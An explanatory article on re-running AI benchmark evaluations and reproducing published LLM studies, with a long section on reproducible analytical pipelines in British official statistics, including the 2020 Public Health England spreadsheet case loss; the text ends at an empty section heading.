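# Reproducible results and re-runnable code in AI evaluation and third-party audit

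## What it takes to re-run an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work like a school exam. A team gives the model a fixed set of questions, marks the replies and reports a percentage. Developers publish these percentages in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Customers use them to compare models, as do third-party auditors, which are organisations independent of the developer that examine its claims. Most readers of a system card never see the replies. The percentage they see is the result of many steps, and they can check it only if someone other than its author can run those steps again.

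### From one question to a percentage

A hypothetical evaluation has 200 multiple-choice questions on astronomy. One item (the usual word for a single question or task) is "Which planet has the shortest day?", with the options A, Mercury; B, Earth; C, Jupiter; D, Neptune. The answer key gives C. The test writer has already chosen both the question and the key.

A template wraps each question in a prompt. It may add an instruction to reply with one letter, a few solved examples, or nothing. Software called a harness sends the prompt to one version of the model under particular settings, then collects and scores the reply. One setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of each word is. Another limits the length of the reply, and a low limit can cut it off before the model gives its answer.

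A model might answer a multiple-choice question with "A day on Jupiter lasts about ten hours, so C," where C is correct. The score then depends on the rule the grading program uses to find the letter. A program that looks for a line beginning with "Answer:" finds none and marks the reply unreadable. One that takes the first capital letter standing alone picks up the "A" of "A day" and marks the model wrong. One that takes the last such letter gives credit for C.

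The harness then compares the letter with the key and averages 200 verdicts into one number. Someone has to decide what to divide by and, if the model gets several trials (attempts) at each item, whether to report the mean or the best. The whole chain is called the evaluation pipeline. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) split it into five stages (dataset, prompt, generation of the reply, extraction and scoring, averaging), give a formal model of them, and treat a score as the output of all five together.

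Some evaluations use longer tasks, such as repairing a program. The model then needs a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work in many steps, and the scaffold introduces further choices. The terms are used loosely; *Harness-Bench* (2026), for example, compares seven scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, and calls them "harnesses".

### Repeatable, reproducible, replicable

A result is repeatable if the team that produced it can get it again by re-running its own evaluation. It is reproducible if another team gets a matching result with the original code, data and settings. It is replicable if another team reaches the same finding with its own code or data.

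Fields define these three words differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, long used "reproduction" and "replication" the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that it was swapping them to match the other sciences, so a computing paper from 2019 may mean by "replication" what a later one means by "reproduction". The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), an American report covering all the sciences, distinguishes the two by whether a study collects its own data, as a replication must. Machine-learning researchers use the words even more loosely. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers that described themselves with one of the three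 words and sorted them into eight topics, including the quality of data labels and the choice between competing models. Only about 17% dealt mainly with reproducibility in the strict sense.

Definitions of replication conflict even in ordinary cases, such as when a second team writes its own harness but asks the same 200 questions. Raff and colleagues would count this as an attempt at replication because the code is new, but it would not count under the National Academies' definition because the data are reused. It is safer to state what the second team reused than to rely on the word "replication".

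A re-run also does not have to match the original exactly. ACM asks for agreement within a stated precision. The National Academies consider it reasonable to expect identical output from most computations, but accept a range where, for example, parallel processors add numbers in a different order. In *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, an essay for the OECD, Gundersen distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility. In the first, the outcome is identical, item by item. In the second, the outcome differs but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion. In the third, a different analysis still leads to that conclusion. In the astronomy test, the first degree would mean the same reply to all 200 questions. The second would mean that some replies changed but model X still beat model Y by the same statistical test.

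Gundersen adds that the narrowest re-run, which uses the same code and data, gives the weakest evidence for a finding. Getting the same output shows only that the result carries over to another computer, whereas a team that rewrites everything and still agrees gives a much stronger reason to believe the finding. For someone checking a published score, though, the narrow re-run can help locate an error in a way the broad one can't. If the score changes when nothing was supposed to, the fault lies in the record, the software or the model.

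### Stored answers and new answers

Re-scoring means computing the score again from the model's stored replies, without calling the model. Re-generation means calling the model again and scoring its new replies. Berriche and colleagues use both, and the Jupiter example shows why. Anyone with the stored reply can apply all three letter-finding rules to it, and any difference in the score comes from the rule alone. A change to the prompt, the temperature or the length cap needs new replies, because the old ones don't show what the model would have written.

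Re-scoring stored replies catches errors in extraction, the answer key and the arithmetic, but it cannot show whether those replies are typical of the model. Many evaluations use a second model to grade the answers. Re-scoring then calls that grader again, and it may have changed since the original run, so Berriche and colleagues recommend fixing the grader's version, prompt and settings.

Re-generating a model's answers shows how much its score varies by chance. If the model has probability *pᵢ* of getting item *i* right, and items vary independently, the standard deviation of the score across re-runs is √(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *n*, where *n* is the number of items. If the probability is 0.71 for each of the 200 astronomy items, the standard deviation is 3.2 percentage points. If the model always gets the same 142 items right and the other 58 wrong, the standard deviation is zero, though the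 average score is still 71%. One run cannot distinguish these two models, so the number of trials belongs in the record. Cost often limits evaluations to one trial. *Harness-Bench* ran each combination of task, model and scaffold once, at temperature 1.0, and lists this among its limitations. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but may not eliminate it.

Sometimes evaluators can no longer regenerate a model's outputs. For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) had eight models on one commercial service identify the structure of prompts several times. When he queried the service again in August 2026, about ten weeks after the measurements, it had withdrawn four of the eight. He could still redo most of the analysis offline because he had kept 293 raw outputs.

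An evaluation log is the stored record of every prompt, reply, tool call, setting and score. Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes one for each run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, part of Inspect's documentation, each log contains the task, model and settings, along with the input, output, target and score for each item. If a reviewer corrects a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value beside the new one and has fields for the reviewer's name and reason. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that a user can also score an old log with a new scorer or a different grader model. By default, Inspect keeps the old scores and adds the new ones beside them. An option overwrites the old scores instead, which an auditor would have good reason to avoid.

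### What a second team needs

| Record | Question it settles |
|---|---|
| Items and answer key | Did both teams ask the same questions and accept the same answers? |
| Exact prompts, with any solved examples | Could the wording explain a gap? |
| Version of the code | Which state of the harness produced the score? |
| Software environment: operating system, libraries, hardware | Will the code run, and will it compute the same thing? |
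| Model version, provider and date | Did the same model reply? |
| Settings | Did chance or a cut-off reply play a part? |
| Number of trials per item | How much does the score move between runs? |
| Extraction, scoring and averaging rules | What is the percentage a percentage of? |
| Evaluation log | Do the stored replies yield the reported score? |

Version pinning means fixing and recording the exact version of the code, data, software and model. Researchers broadly accept the need for it. Of 89 respondents to the survey in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), 87 thought it essential to name the model, and 82% thought it important to give the exact version. Practice lags behind, even in careful work. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) provides its code, prompts, sample identifiers and extraction scripts, but its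 configuration file lists the model's revision as "null", so a second team cannot tell from that file alone which revision to download.

For a long time, researchers described all of this in the prose of a methods section. The National Academies concluded that a methods section cannot hold enough information when a result depends on complex computation and large amounts of data. Berriche and colleagues compared the documentation of eight cybersecurity benchmarks (published sets of test items with a scoring method) with the released code, checking nine pipeline settings for each. Of the 72 settings, the documentation left 36 undefined and contradicted the code on 8. In one of those 8 cases, the CyberMetric paper reports a temperature of 1.0 and two other sampling values, but the released script sets none of them and uses whatever defaults are in place.

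A script that runs from start to finish cannot leave such gaps, because the computer must do something definite at each step. It also fixes the order of the steps. Researchers often work in notebooks, documents that let them run pieces of code one at a time and in any order, so the saved notebook may not match the sequence that produced the published number. British government statisticians replaced manual steps with version-controlled code for much the same reasons. As Gundersen points out, a script is still not enough by itself, because it depends on other software, hardware and data. In one effort that the National Academies cite, researchers tried to build the software behind 231 computer-systems studies and succeeded with 108.

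### Twenty unreadable answers

In the invented astronomy test, the harness marks 142 replies correct, 38 wrong and 20 unreadable. The score is 71.0% (142/200) if unreadable replies count as wrong and 78.9% (142/180) if the team drops them.

Published evaluations differ on whether to count failed responses as wrong or leave them out. *JMed48k* (2026), built on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable replies and failed connections as wrong, so that a model cannot raise its score by declining hard questions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out, though the choice hardly mattered there because it affected only 71 of 102,048 cases. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also leaves them out, after a manual inspection found that 47% held several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of words,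 and 22% had problems such as endless repetition. The paper's reason is that the models were at fault rather than the extraction program. This seems odd, since there is at least as good a case for counting a model's own failures as wrong.

Either rule for unreadable replies is defensible when the team states it. Suppose the developer of the astronomy test publishes only "78.9% on 200 questions". No whole number of correct answers out of 200 gives 78.9% (157 gives 78.5% and 158 gives 79.0%), so an alert reader could work out that some items were left out of the count, but not how many. Both 142 out of 180 and 150 out of 190 round to 78.9%, but counting unreadable replies as wrong would turn them into 71.0% and 75.0%. A second team that reruns the test, counts unreadable replies as wrong and gets 70.0% can't tell from the published figure whether the gap of nearly nine points comes from the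 rule, a change in the model, chance or a bug. The rule can also reverse a ranking. If the first model got 142 out of 180, a rival with 150 correct answers and no unreadable replies scores 75.0%, which is ahead when unreadable replies count as wrong and behind when they are excluded. With the log, the second team could compute the first model's score under both rules in seconds.

*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against Australian clinical policy, shows that disclosure takes little space. The paper separates unreadable replies from timeouts and a rejected connection, and states that nobody re-queried the models to get better replies. It also reports that under the other rule, Claude Fable 5 would lose 1.2 points and end at 81.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would lose 0.6 and end at 73.7%.

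Undocumented rules can also exist outside the harness. Sarkar had measured some cases in more than one session and had to choose which session to keep. Models returned the same set of parts on every call in 35 of 127 cases under one reasonable rule, and in 26 under another. He had earlier applied one of these rules without recording it.

### Who can run it again, and what agreement proves

A developer can re-run everything, since it holds the model, the code and the items, but it also has the most to gain from a good score. A contracted evaluator may get access to private items or unreleased models, on terms the developer helps set. Political science has a precedent for paid checking. The National Academies describe a journal that contracts a university to re-run the computations in every article before publication. Checking each article takes about eight hours, and only 8 of the first 116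 reproduced on the first attempt.

Members of the public can re-run a whole evaluation when the test items are public and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are free to download. When a model runs only on a company's servers, they can select it only by name. Sarkar notes that he could not verify which weights produced the replies, and that an unannounced update under the same name would look just like random variation.

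Two runs can agree and both be wrong, whoever does them. If the astronomy key wrongly gave Neptune the shortest day, every re-run would mark the correct answer, Jupiter, as wrong and match the original score exactly. The National Academies make the same point about faulty code, and add that sharing the code at least gives others a chance to find the fault. Outdated material causes a similar problem. The *AusClinBench* team set aside 28 results because the rule text supplied with an item on rheumatic fever contained a superseded clause. In Sarkar's study, the larger of two Mistral models was slightly more consistent from run to run, but it recovered only 84% of the structure marked in the prompts, against 94% for the smaller one.

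## Reproducible analytical pipelines in British official statistics

British government bodies publish official statistics on subjects such as crime, health, education and the economy, many of them quarterly, monthly or weekly. Like a benchmark score, each figure is the product of many steps that readers never see. Since 2017, government statisticians have been rewriting some of these steps as code, and they call the result a reproducible analytical pipeline (RAP).

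### A release made by hand

Matt Upson, a data scientist at the Government Digital Service (GDS), described the older way of producing official statistics in *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines* (2017), a post on the Data in government blog. Someone extracts data from a database, a spreadsheet or a plain file and works on them in a commercial statistics package, and perhaps also in a spreadsheet. They paste the finished tables into a word processor, convert the document to PDF and publish it on GOV.UK. Several people usually do this in parallel for different parts of the same release.

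Each transfer between programs can introduce a mistake. A statistician might paste last quarter's table, or paste this quarter's before a colleague corrects it. Staff check each publication meticulously, but by hand, and they have to repeat the manual steps after a late correction.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines* (2021) described two common problems with record-keeping. One person could change a file, or delete an earlier version, without anyone else knowing. And some processes had become black boxes that only one member of staff understood.

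### The spreadsheet that lost 15,841 cases

In autumn 2020 Public Health England (PHE), then the agency that counted COVID-19 cases in England, received test results from commercial laboratories as plain text files. It had set up an automatic process to load them into Excel templates and pass them to government dashboards and NHS contact tracers. According to BBC News' *Excel*, PHE's developers had chosen XLS, a file format from 1987 in which a template could hold only about 65,000 rows. Each test result took up several rows, so each template held only about 1,400 cases, and the process left off the rest.

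Public Health England (PHE) noticed the missing cases on the night of Friday 2 October. *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that 15,841 cases had been left out of the daily figures since 25 September. PHE had reported 50,786 cases for the same days, so it had missed nearly a quarter of the total. On 2 October the public dashboard showed 6,968 new cases and omitted 4,786, according to the Times & Star's *Glitch meant almost 16,000 Covid-19 cases went unreported*. PHE added the missing cases to the totals for 3 and 4 October, which made those days artificially high. People who had tested positive received their results as normal, but contact tracers got the details late.

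The process was already automatic and repeated one bad choice, its file format, every time it ran. Nobody had mistyped or mispasted anything. A modern script that wrote to the same format would have lost the same cases. PHE needed a check that compared the number of cases going in with the number coming out and stopped the process when they differed. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told Parliament that a file-size limit would not necessarily appear on a flowchart of the system. Sheila Bird, a biostatistician, complained through the Science Media Centre that PHE had not explained how the fault came to light or when it arose. A log of the rows read and written in each run would have shown when it arose.

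### The first pipeline

In late 2016, GDS began working with the statisticians at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) who produced economic estimates for the sectors the department covers. Together they rebuilt part of that release, aiming to be able to reproduce everything they did on a given day at any later date.

They started by writing the steps as code in R, a free programming language for statistics. One program could then do work that had been spread over several, with no copying in between. But readers can't tell from the code alone what happened in a given run, because analysts often edit a script by hand between runs, or even during one. *Ways of working*, the Office for National Statistics' guidance for its own analysts, recommends a configuration file, a separate file that holds settings such as the name of the input file, the dates and the model parameters. Anyone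 can then see which settings a run used without reading the whole program.

The team kept the code in git, a version control program that records who made each change, what they changed and why. They hosted it on GitHub, a website for sharing code, which they could set to refuse any change until a second person had reviewed it. In one example from the Data in government post, a DCMS data scientist fixed a minor bug and a GDS data scientist checked the fix. GitHub recorded who checked which change, whereas under the old process a manager might have known only that someone had checked the tables.

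The team also bundled the code into a package with documentation and sample data, and wrote unit tests. A unit test checks that one small piece of code returns the known answer for a given input. For instance, a function that calculates percentage growth should return 25 when a figure goes from 80 to 100. If the team later found a case the function got wrong, they could add it as another test. An online service ran all the tests whenever someone proposed a change, and by March 2017 it had tested the main version of the code 619 times. Another tool listed the lines of code that no test had run.

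These tests cover the code, so the team added separate checks on the data. One compared the newest values with those of earlier years and raised a warning if they fell outside a statistical threshold. This check might well have missed the truncation in PHE's totals, since 6,968 cases in a day was plausible that autumn. Comparing the number of cases in the input and output would have caught the error immediately.

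Code in R usually depends on packages that other people have written, which depend on further packages, all updated on their own schedules. The team used a tool called packrat to store the packages alongside the project. Upson wrote that without something like this, a team might be unable to repeat its own work a year later. The last step, still only planned in March 2017, was to produce the report itself in R Markdown, a document format that holds text and code in one file, so that a sentence such as "this measure increased by X%" would take its number from the same run as the tables.

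Outsiders could run the code on published data from the 2016 release, but they could not produce the whole publication because it needed data the department had not published.

### Minimum and further levels

An early draft standard, the Government Statistical Service's *Alpha MVP for RAP* (2019), sorted good practice into "Essential", "Nice to have" and "Gold standard". Its items ranged from code that works on another machine to a YouTube video of the workflow in use. The current standard comes from the Analysis Function, the cross-government network of people who do analysis. The Analysis Function's *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP)* gives seven minimum requirements. A team must:

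- keep manual steps to a minimum and document any that remain;
- use open-source software, preferably R or Python;
- have the work peer reviewed;
- keep an audit trail with version control;
- make the code open to anyone;
- follow existing guidance on quality assurance;
- comment the code well and keep the documentation with it.

There are two exceptions. A team that cannot automate its whole process, for example because access to a database is restricted, applies the requirements to the part it can automate. A team with confidential content can limit sharing of its code to the department. The Analysis Function also lists ten practices beyond the minimum, including unit testing, validation of input data, logging and dependency management (keeping track of the outside packages the code needs).

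The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has its own minimum for its staff, summarised in 15 points in Office for National Statistics' *The ONS RAP standards at a glance*. It covers one-off analysis as well as regular publications. Its "gold standard" is a pipeline that another analyst could reproduce with no help beyond the code, the documentation and the data. In NHS England's *Levels of RAP*, similar practices form three successive levels. The standards do not agree on what is basic:

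| Practice | 2017 prototype | Analysis Function | Office for National Statistics | NHS England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version control | yes | minimum | minimum | first level |
| Peer review | yes | minimum | minimum | first level |
| Few manual steps | yes | minimum | minimum | second level |
| Sharing the code | public | public, with exceptions | plan to publish, if appropriate | with other analysts |
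| Tests of the code | yes | further practice | minimum, manual or automated | third level |
| Validation of input data | two simple checks | further practice | not a separate point | second level |
| Managing dependencies | packages stored | further practice | minimum: document them | third level |

The last row matters most for anyone who wants to re-run old work. Upson thought a project that ignored its dependencies would probably "fail at the first hurdle of reproducibility", yet a team can meet the Analysis Function's minimum without managing them at all. Its code may be public and peer reviewed but no longer run two years later. Input validation is a similar concern. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which took over PHE's health protection work in 2021, grades its pipelines bronze, silver and gold. Bronze requires quality checks throughout the pipeline, but automated validation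 of the input data is required only from silver.

### End-to-end RAP

A pipeline can meet a minimum standard even if someone has to download a file at the start and email a table at the end. The Data Science Campus, part of ONS, uses the term "end-to-end RAP" for a system that automates those steps too. Its *End-to-End RAP* describes a system in which software collects the data on a schedule, runs the processing and checks in the cloud, and delivers the tables and reports. People can change the inputs only through defined routes, such as a parameter file or an approved form. The system logs each run's inputs, code version and outputs so that staff can trace where a number came from.

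The examples of what to avoid are common office practices. In one, someone double-checks a number with a script on their own laptop and records neither the result nor the version of the script. In another, someone edits a chart in PowerPoint after the code has produced it, so the published chart no longer matches the code's output.

Building an automated system takes time, training and sometimes new infrastructure, and the result can be hard to debug. A team close to a deadline also loses the option of a quick informal fix, so the Data Science Campus advises planning fallbacks in advance, such as a manual approval step. Automation can remove a chance to catch errors, since a person who starts the run each morning may notice a file that looks too short. The ONS guidance on ways of working allows more manual work. It asks for scripts that run from start to finish, but says that this does not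 mean automating everything. Analysts can make manual checks afterwards, using logs and quality reports saved during the run.

### What held teams back

The Office for Statistics Regulation began its review of RAP in autumn 2020 and published it in March 2021. Its staff spoke to 24 organisations and teams, including PHE, and 19 of the 24 produced statistics. They also drew on civil service surveys, earlier regulatory work and written contributions. Some interviewees came forward after an open invitation, so the staff probably heard more from people interested in RAP than from those who had never considered it.

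Even so, the regulator found no organisation that used RAP by default for all its analysis, and only a small proportion of official statistics came from such pipelines. Of the 1,060 government analysts who responded to a 2020 survey, nearly 400 had not heard of RAP and nearly 300 rarely or never wrote code at work. Some people thought RAP simply meant automating a task in R, which leaves out review and version control, while others thought it was only for data scientists or for work that repeats.

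Enthusiasts also had to persuade their managers, and some had spent up to two years preparing business cases to prove that a pipeline would save money. Introductory courses were often too generic to apply to real work, and analysts without a project to start on soon forgot what they had learned. By 2021, R and Python were fairly easy to get, but version control and code-sharing sites were not, and many departments blocked GitHub over security concerns. While waiting for version control software, the Department for Transport set milestones for its code and had a committee review it.

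Some pipelines failed after specialists built them and handed them over, because the teams responsible for the statistics lacked the skills or confidence to run them. The regulator concluded that pipelines last longer when the statisticians who publish the figures build them, with support. Its ten recommendations are mostly about leadership, training and mentoring, and only one is mainly about tools.

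### The 2022 strategy and the count of adopters

The government responded with the Analysis Function's *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP) strategy* (2022), which runs to 2026 and aims to make RAP the default for quantitative analysis. The strategy sets goals for tools, capability and culture. The Analysis Function asked every organisation for a plan by December 2022, and estimated that most analysts could learn the method in three months if they worked on a pipeline with a mentor at least one day a week. It also reported that, where adoption was partial, teams wrote their analysis as code to save time but left out rigorous version control and testing, so their leaders never saw the gains in quality.

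The best count of adoption covers a single organisation. Munro, Delong-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing best practice for reproducibility in government*, audited all 73 of its regular publications against the seven minimum requirements. Twelve met all seven, and the average publication met 4.36. The team repeats the scoring every month, which makes it more useful than a one-off survey, but the scorers also run the conversion programme.

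For government as a whole, the main source is the annual survey of analysts, whose results ONS has published for 2020 to 2023. The share of respondents who said they code regularly or all the time rose from 51.6% in 2020 to 58.9% in 2022, then fell to 55.3% in 2023. ONS's *Data collection* describes the trend as a gradual increase, without reflecting the fall in 2023. Respondents choose whether to take part, and many receive their invitations from RAP champions, who volunteer to promote the method in their departments. The champions' links brought in 33.9% of respondents in 2020 and 50.9% in 2023, so the later samples may lean further towards people who already like RAP. ONS tells readers not to use the results to estimate absolute frequencies. Yet the 2022 strategy relies on the survey to measure analysts' capability, and ONS's plan uses it to judge whether staff who are adopting RAP feel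 supported.

Coding regularly also falls well short of running a pipeline. The Office for National Statistics' *Coding frequency and tools*, from an earlier survey wave, covers respondents in one civil service grade. Of a stated sample of 279, 71 regularly used version control, 59 regularly wrote unit tests and 18 were in teams that regularly published their code. The percentages are uncertain because an accompanying table of scores adds up to 310 people, but about a quarter regularly used version control on either total.

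There appears to be no public figure for 2025 or 2026 on the share of official statistics that RAPs produce. In May 2026 the 2023 wave was still the newest on the survey's website. The Analysis Function's *Departmental Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP) plans* links to plans for every year from 2023 to 2026, but these describe what departments intend to do. In its annual report for 2024 to 2025, the Analysis Function counts over 17,000 government analysts and mentions updated guidance on code quality and an event for RAP champions, but does not give the number of publications that have moved to RAP. The strongest recent claim is in the Department for Education's *Getting started with RAP*, which says RAP is the default for all the department's analysis, including one-off work, in proportion to the task. This is an expectation, and finding out how many analysts meet it would take a count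 like that of Munro and colleagues.

### Does it make the statistics better?

The Centre for Crime and Justice at ONS used to make its Nature of Crime tables mainly with Excel and SPSS, a commercial statistics package. According to the regulator's review, the work took thirteen analysts three weeks, but after the team rewrote the process in R and Python, it took one analyst less than an hour. Adding nine new tables took an hour. The staff used the time they saved to publish a historical series and develop new estimates of crime related to COVID-19.

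This is one team's before-and-after figure, and the regulator chose it as a success story. It leaves out the time spent building the pipeline, for which interested staff set aside two days a week. The Office for Statistics Regulation later retold the case with the same numbers, adding that the team had since shared its own code package and begun checking code by programming in pairs. The figure doesn't directly measure accuracy, but faster runs plausibly help. A team that finds an error the day before publication can fix it and regenerate every table if a full run takes an hour, but has to patch the tables by hand if it takes three weeks.

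The evidence that RAP improves quality is mostly testimony. The regulator heard that rewriting old processes helps staff understand them and gives them a chance to find and fix errors, but its review gives no count of errors found. The Department for Transport reported more standardised checks on its road safety figures. Public Health Scotland, which published the code behind its hospital mortality ratios, said outside feedback had improved the statistics. In *Listen to your enthusiasts*, Heald recalls how keen statisticians there persuaded him, as their head of profession, to back the method. These people know the work and their accounts are credible, but nearly all of them had already decided in favour of RAP. Munro and colleagues report that 97% of training participants said they understood RAP better afterwards, which is also a self-assessment.

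Better evidence would not be hard to collect. ONS already recommends a parallel run, in which a team runs the new pipeline alongside the old process and compares the results. Each difference comes from a mistake in either the old spreadsheets or the new code. If the organisation that Munro and colleagues audited logged these differences as it converted its 73 publications, it would have the error count that is missing from the case for RAP.

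Some problems would remain with any pipeline. The 2022 strategy reports that analysts could not reproduce earlier work when someone upstream had changed the source data without keeping the old version. The same code can then give a different answer, as it can when a company updates an AI model without changing its name. The strategy asks analysts to work with data engineers to version source data, but the analysts often do not control those data. Versioning also doesn't correct errors in the data, so if a hospital records the wrong diagnosis, the pipeline will carry it into the published table.

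A wrong method is harder to spot because everything appears to work. According to the ONS guidance, code that runs without errors and gives plausible results may still not do what its author intended. Peer reviewers may catch the fault, but the Analysis Function's minimum requires them to confirm that the process is reproducible and meets the other requirements, which a reviewer could do for a pipeline that uses the wrong formula. Even if PHE had kept its loading code in git, had the code reviewed and stored every package it used, a second analyst re-running it would have lost the same 15,841 cases.

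## Attempts to repeat published studies of commercial models

Some economics journals re-run a researcher's code before publishing the paper, and software-engineering conferences give badges to papers whose code reviewers have examined. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) studied whether research can still be reproduced when its code depends on a commercial model. Of 69 papers from 2024 that used OpenAI's models, they got the code of five to run and could not fully reproduce the results of any of those five.

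### What a passed check means

Economists who publish with the American Economic Association submit a replication package of data, code and a README file with instructions. Vilhuber (2024), the association's data editor, said in the talk *Reproducibility in an AI World* that the most basic test is whether the code runs from beginning to end without an error and recreates every figure, table and number in the paper. Many packages make even this hard because they lack a main script that runs all the others in the right order. Only 2,594 (31%) of 8,280 packages from about 20 leading economics journals had one. If the code takes too long to re-run, or uses data that the authors cannot share, the only evidence may be a log file, which shows that the authors ran the code but not that anyone else can.

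By December 2024 Vilhuber had experience with more than 1,700 replication packages, almost none of which used a language model. One that did was a 2023 package by the economist Anton Korinek, which Vilhuber had vetted himself. When he tried to run its simplest example again, the script stopped and waited for someone to type in an access key, although the README described a way to supply the key automatically. He fixed that, and the script then failed because OpenAI had rewritten the software library it calls. Korinek's instructions named the library but not its version, so Vilhuber had installed a recent one. With the old version installed but no credit in his account, he got an error saying that the model "gpt-4-0613" did not exist or that he had no access to it.

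After Vilhuber paid, the script ran but produced a different answer. The 2023 and 2024 outputs both list twenty ways AI could increase inequality, starting with lost jobs and concentrated wealth, but the third item changed from a gap in digital literacy to surveillance. Vilhuber regards nearly all of these obstacles as ordinary software problems that AI makes worse. His 2023 approval was correct, but it showed only that the package had worked for one checker at one time.

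Some conferences award the Association for Computing Machinery's badges to papers. The "available" badge means that the authors have archived their material. The "functional" badge and the higher "reusable" badge mean that reviewers have examined the material's documentation and completeness and whether it runs. Each conference decides how to carry out its reviews. Only the "results validated" badge means that a separate study has confirmed the results. None of the papers that Angermeir and colleagues collected had that badge.

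### From 85 papers to five working packages

Angermeir and colleagues searched the 425 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering and found 78 that ran experiments with large language models. They added seven papers from the Automated Software Engineering 2024 conference, choosing only papers with a badge because they hoped these would have better code. The sample therefore leans slightly towards papers that should be easy to re-run.

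| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Ran experiments with a language model | 85 |
| Used an OpenAI model | 69 |
| Seemed to have complete code and data | 18 |
| Had code that ran, after repairs | 5 |
| Had most of their results reproduced | 2 |
| Had all of their results reproduced | 0 |

Most of the failures had little to do with AI. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to recover. Eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Only 29 gave the temperature, and 50 gave the prompts. Among the 18 packages that looked complete, six lacked files, six had trouble with unspecified software versions and five had faults in the code. Some had more than one of these problems. Retired models, the only obstacle specific to commercial models, affected five. The team did not ask the original authors for help because it wanted an independent test. Their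 help might have made some of the 13 failed packages work.

The badges did not reliably identify usable packages. The paper's breakdown lists 15 papers with the "reusable" badge, though its text also gives 16. Four of these packages were incomplete, three did not work and one lacked adequate documentation. Most of the packages had not changed since the conferences, which suggests that the reviews were lenient or that the software and services around the packages had changed. Angermeir and colleagues could not tell which.

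The researchers put each of the five working studies into a container, which packages a program with the software it needs. They ran each study up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached $500. From these runs they estimated the range that would hold 95% of results, and they counted a published figure as likely to be reproducible if it fell within that range.

| Study | What the model did | Model version in the re-run | Published figures inside the range |
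|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Translated programs into other languages | gpt-4-0613; the original gave no version | None |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Summarised code | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125; the original gave no version | None |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Wrote text-search patterns | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125; the original used a June 2023 version | 5 of 26 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Looked for security flaws in code | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125; the original gave no version | About two-thirds |
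| Xiao and colleagues | Sorted computer log messages into templates | The original had fixed the version | 25 of 32 |

In the program-translation study, Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but they did not specify the version of GPT-4. Angermeir and colleagues chose gpt-4-0613, a version that OpenAI dated June 2023. The package also lacked a ready-made environment for running the translated programs in five languages, so the team built one using the language versions named in the paper. They ran 15 repetitions at about $30 each. For Python, the 95% range was 45.6% to 55.3%, and the best run reached 56%. For Go, Pan and colleagues had reported 85.5%, and the best re-run reached 55%.

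Chance cannot explain a gap of about 28 points when 15 runs stayed within about ten points of each other. The model version could explain it, and so could the rebuilt environment, because a correct translation may fail to run if a compiler or library differs. Angermeir and colleagues changed both at once. If Pan and colleagues had kept their translations, re-scoring them in the new environment would separate the two effects. A score still around 80% would mean the model caused the gap, and a score around 52% would mean the environment did.

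Ahmed and colleagues had reported that adding facts about the code to each prompt improved a model's code summaries. In the re-run, this still helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. The team that re-ran the study suspects that a later version of the model needed different prompts. The package also had no instructions for switching the method on, so the team had to guess.

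"Fully reproduced" was a demanding standard, though. If the original figure and 30 re-runs all came from exactly the same process, each of the 31 numbers would be equally likely to be the highest or the lowest, so the original would lie outside all the others 2 times in 31 (6.5%). The team's range is never wider than the spread of its own runs, so even in a faithful repetition the original would fall outside that range at least that often, unless the scores were so stable that they tied. In a study with 32 figures, about two would fall outside by chance. Xiao and colleagues' log-parsing study had seven outside, most of them narrowly, so it looks much more like a successful repetition than the word "partially" suggests. The translation result, however, fails any reasonable test.

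### Retired models and retired judges

Siddiq and colleagues had also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI withdrew before Angermeir and colleagues began. The code-summary study had mostly used another withdrawn model. Repairing a package does not restore access to such models. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has also lost access to models it once tested.

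Providers can withdraw a model soon after researchers test it. Sarkar, whose study of prompt structure the first section described, finished his measurements on 11 June 2026. On 16 June the service withdrew some of the fifteen models he had named. It withdrew more on 15 July, and by August ten were gone. He cites Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer submit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. Others could still inspect their data and code, but nobody could generate the answers again.

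The model that grades the replies can also become unavailable. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to reproduce three benchmarks of mental-health advice. For one of them, MentalChat16K, the hosted models used as judges were no longer available. Newer models from the same companies gave the same replies lower scores on nearly every measure, with the largest drops in empathy and active listening. Another benchmark had used GPT-4o as its judge, which was still available, and the reproduced scores were almost identical to the published ones. A developer that regrades old replies with a newer judge could therefore report a decline in a model that has not changed.

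Providers can also change a model without retiring it. OpenAI promises that a pinned version, one with a date in its name, stays stable. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test that promise but couldn't, because too few of the studies had pinned a version.

### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

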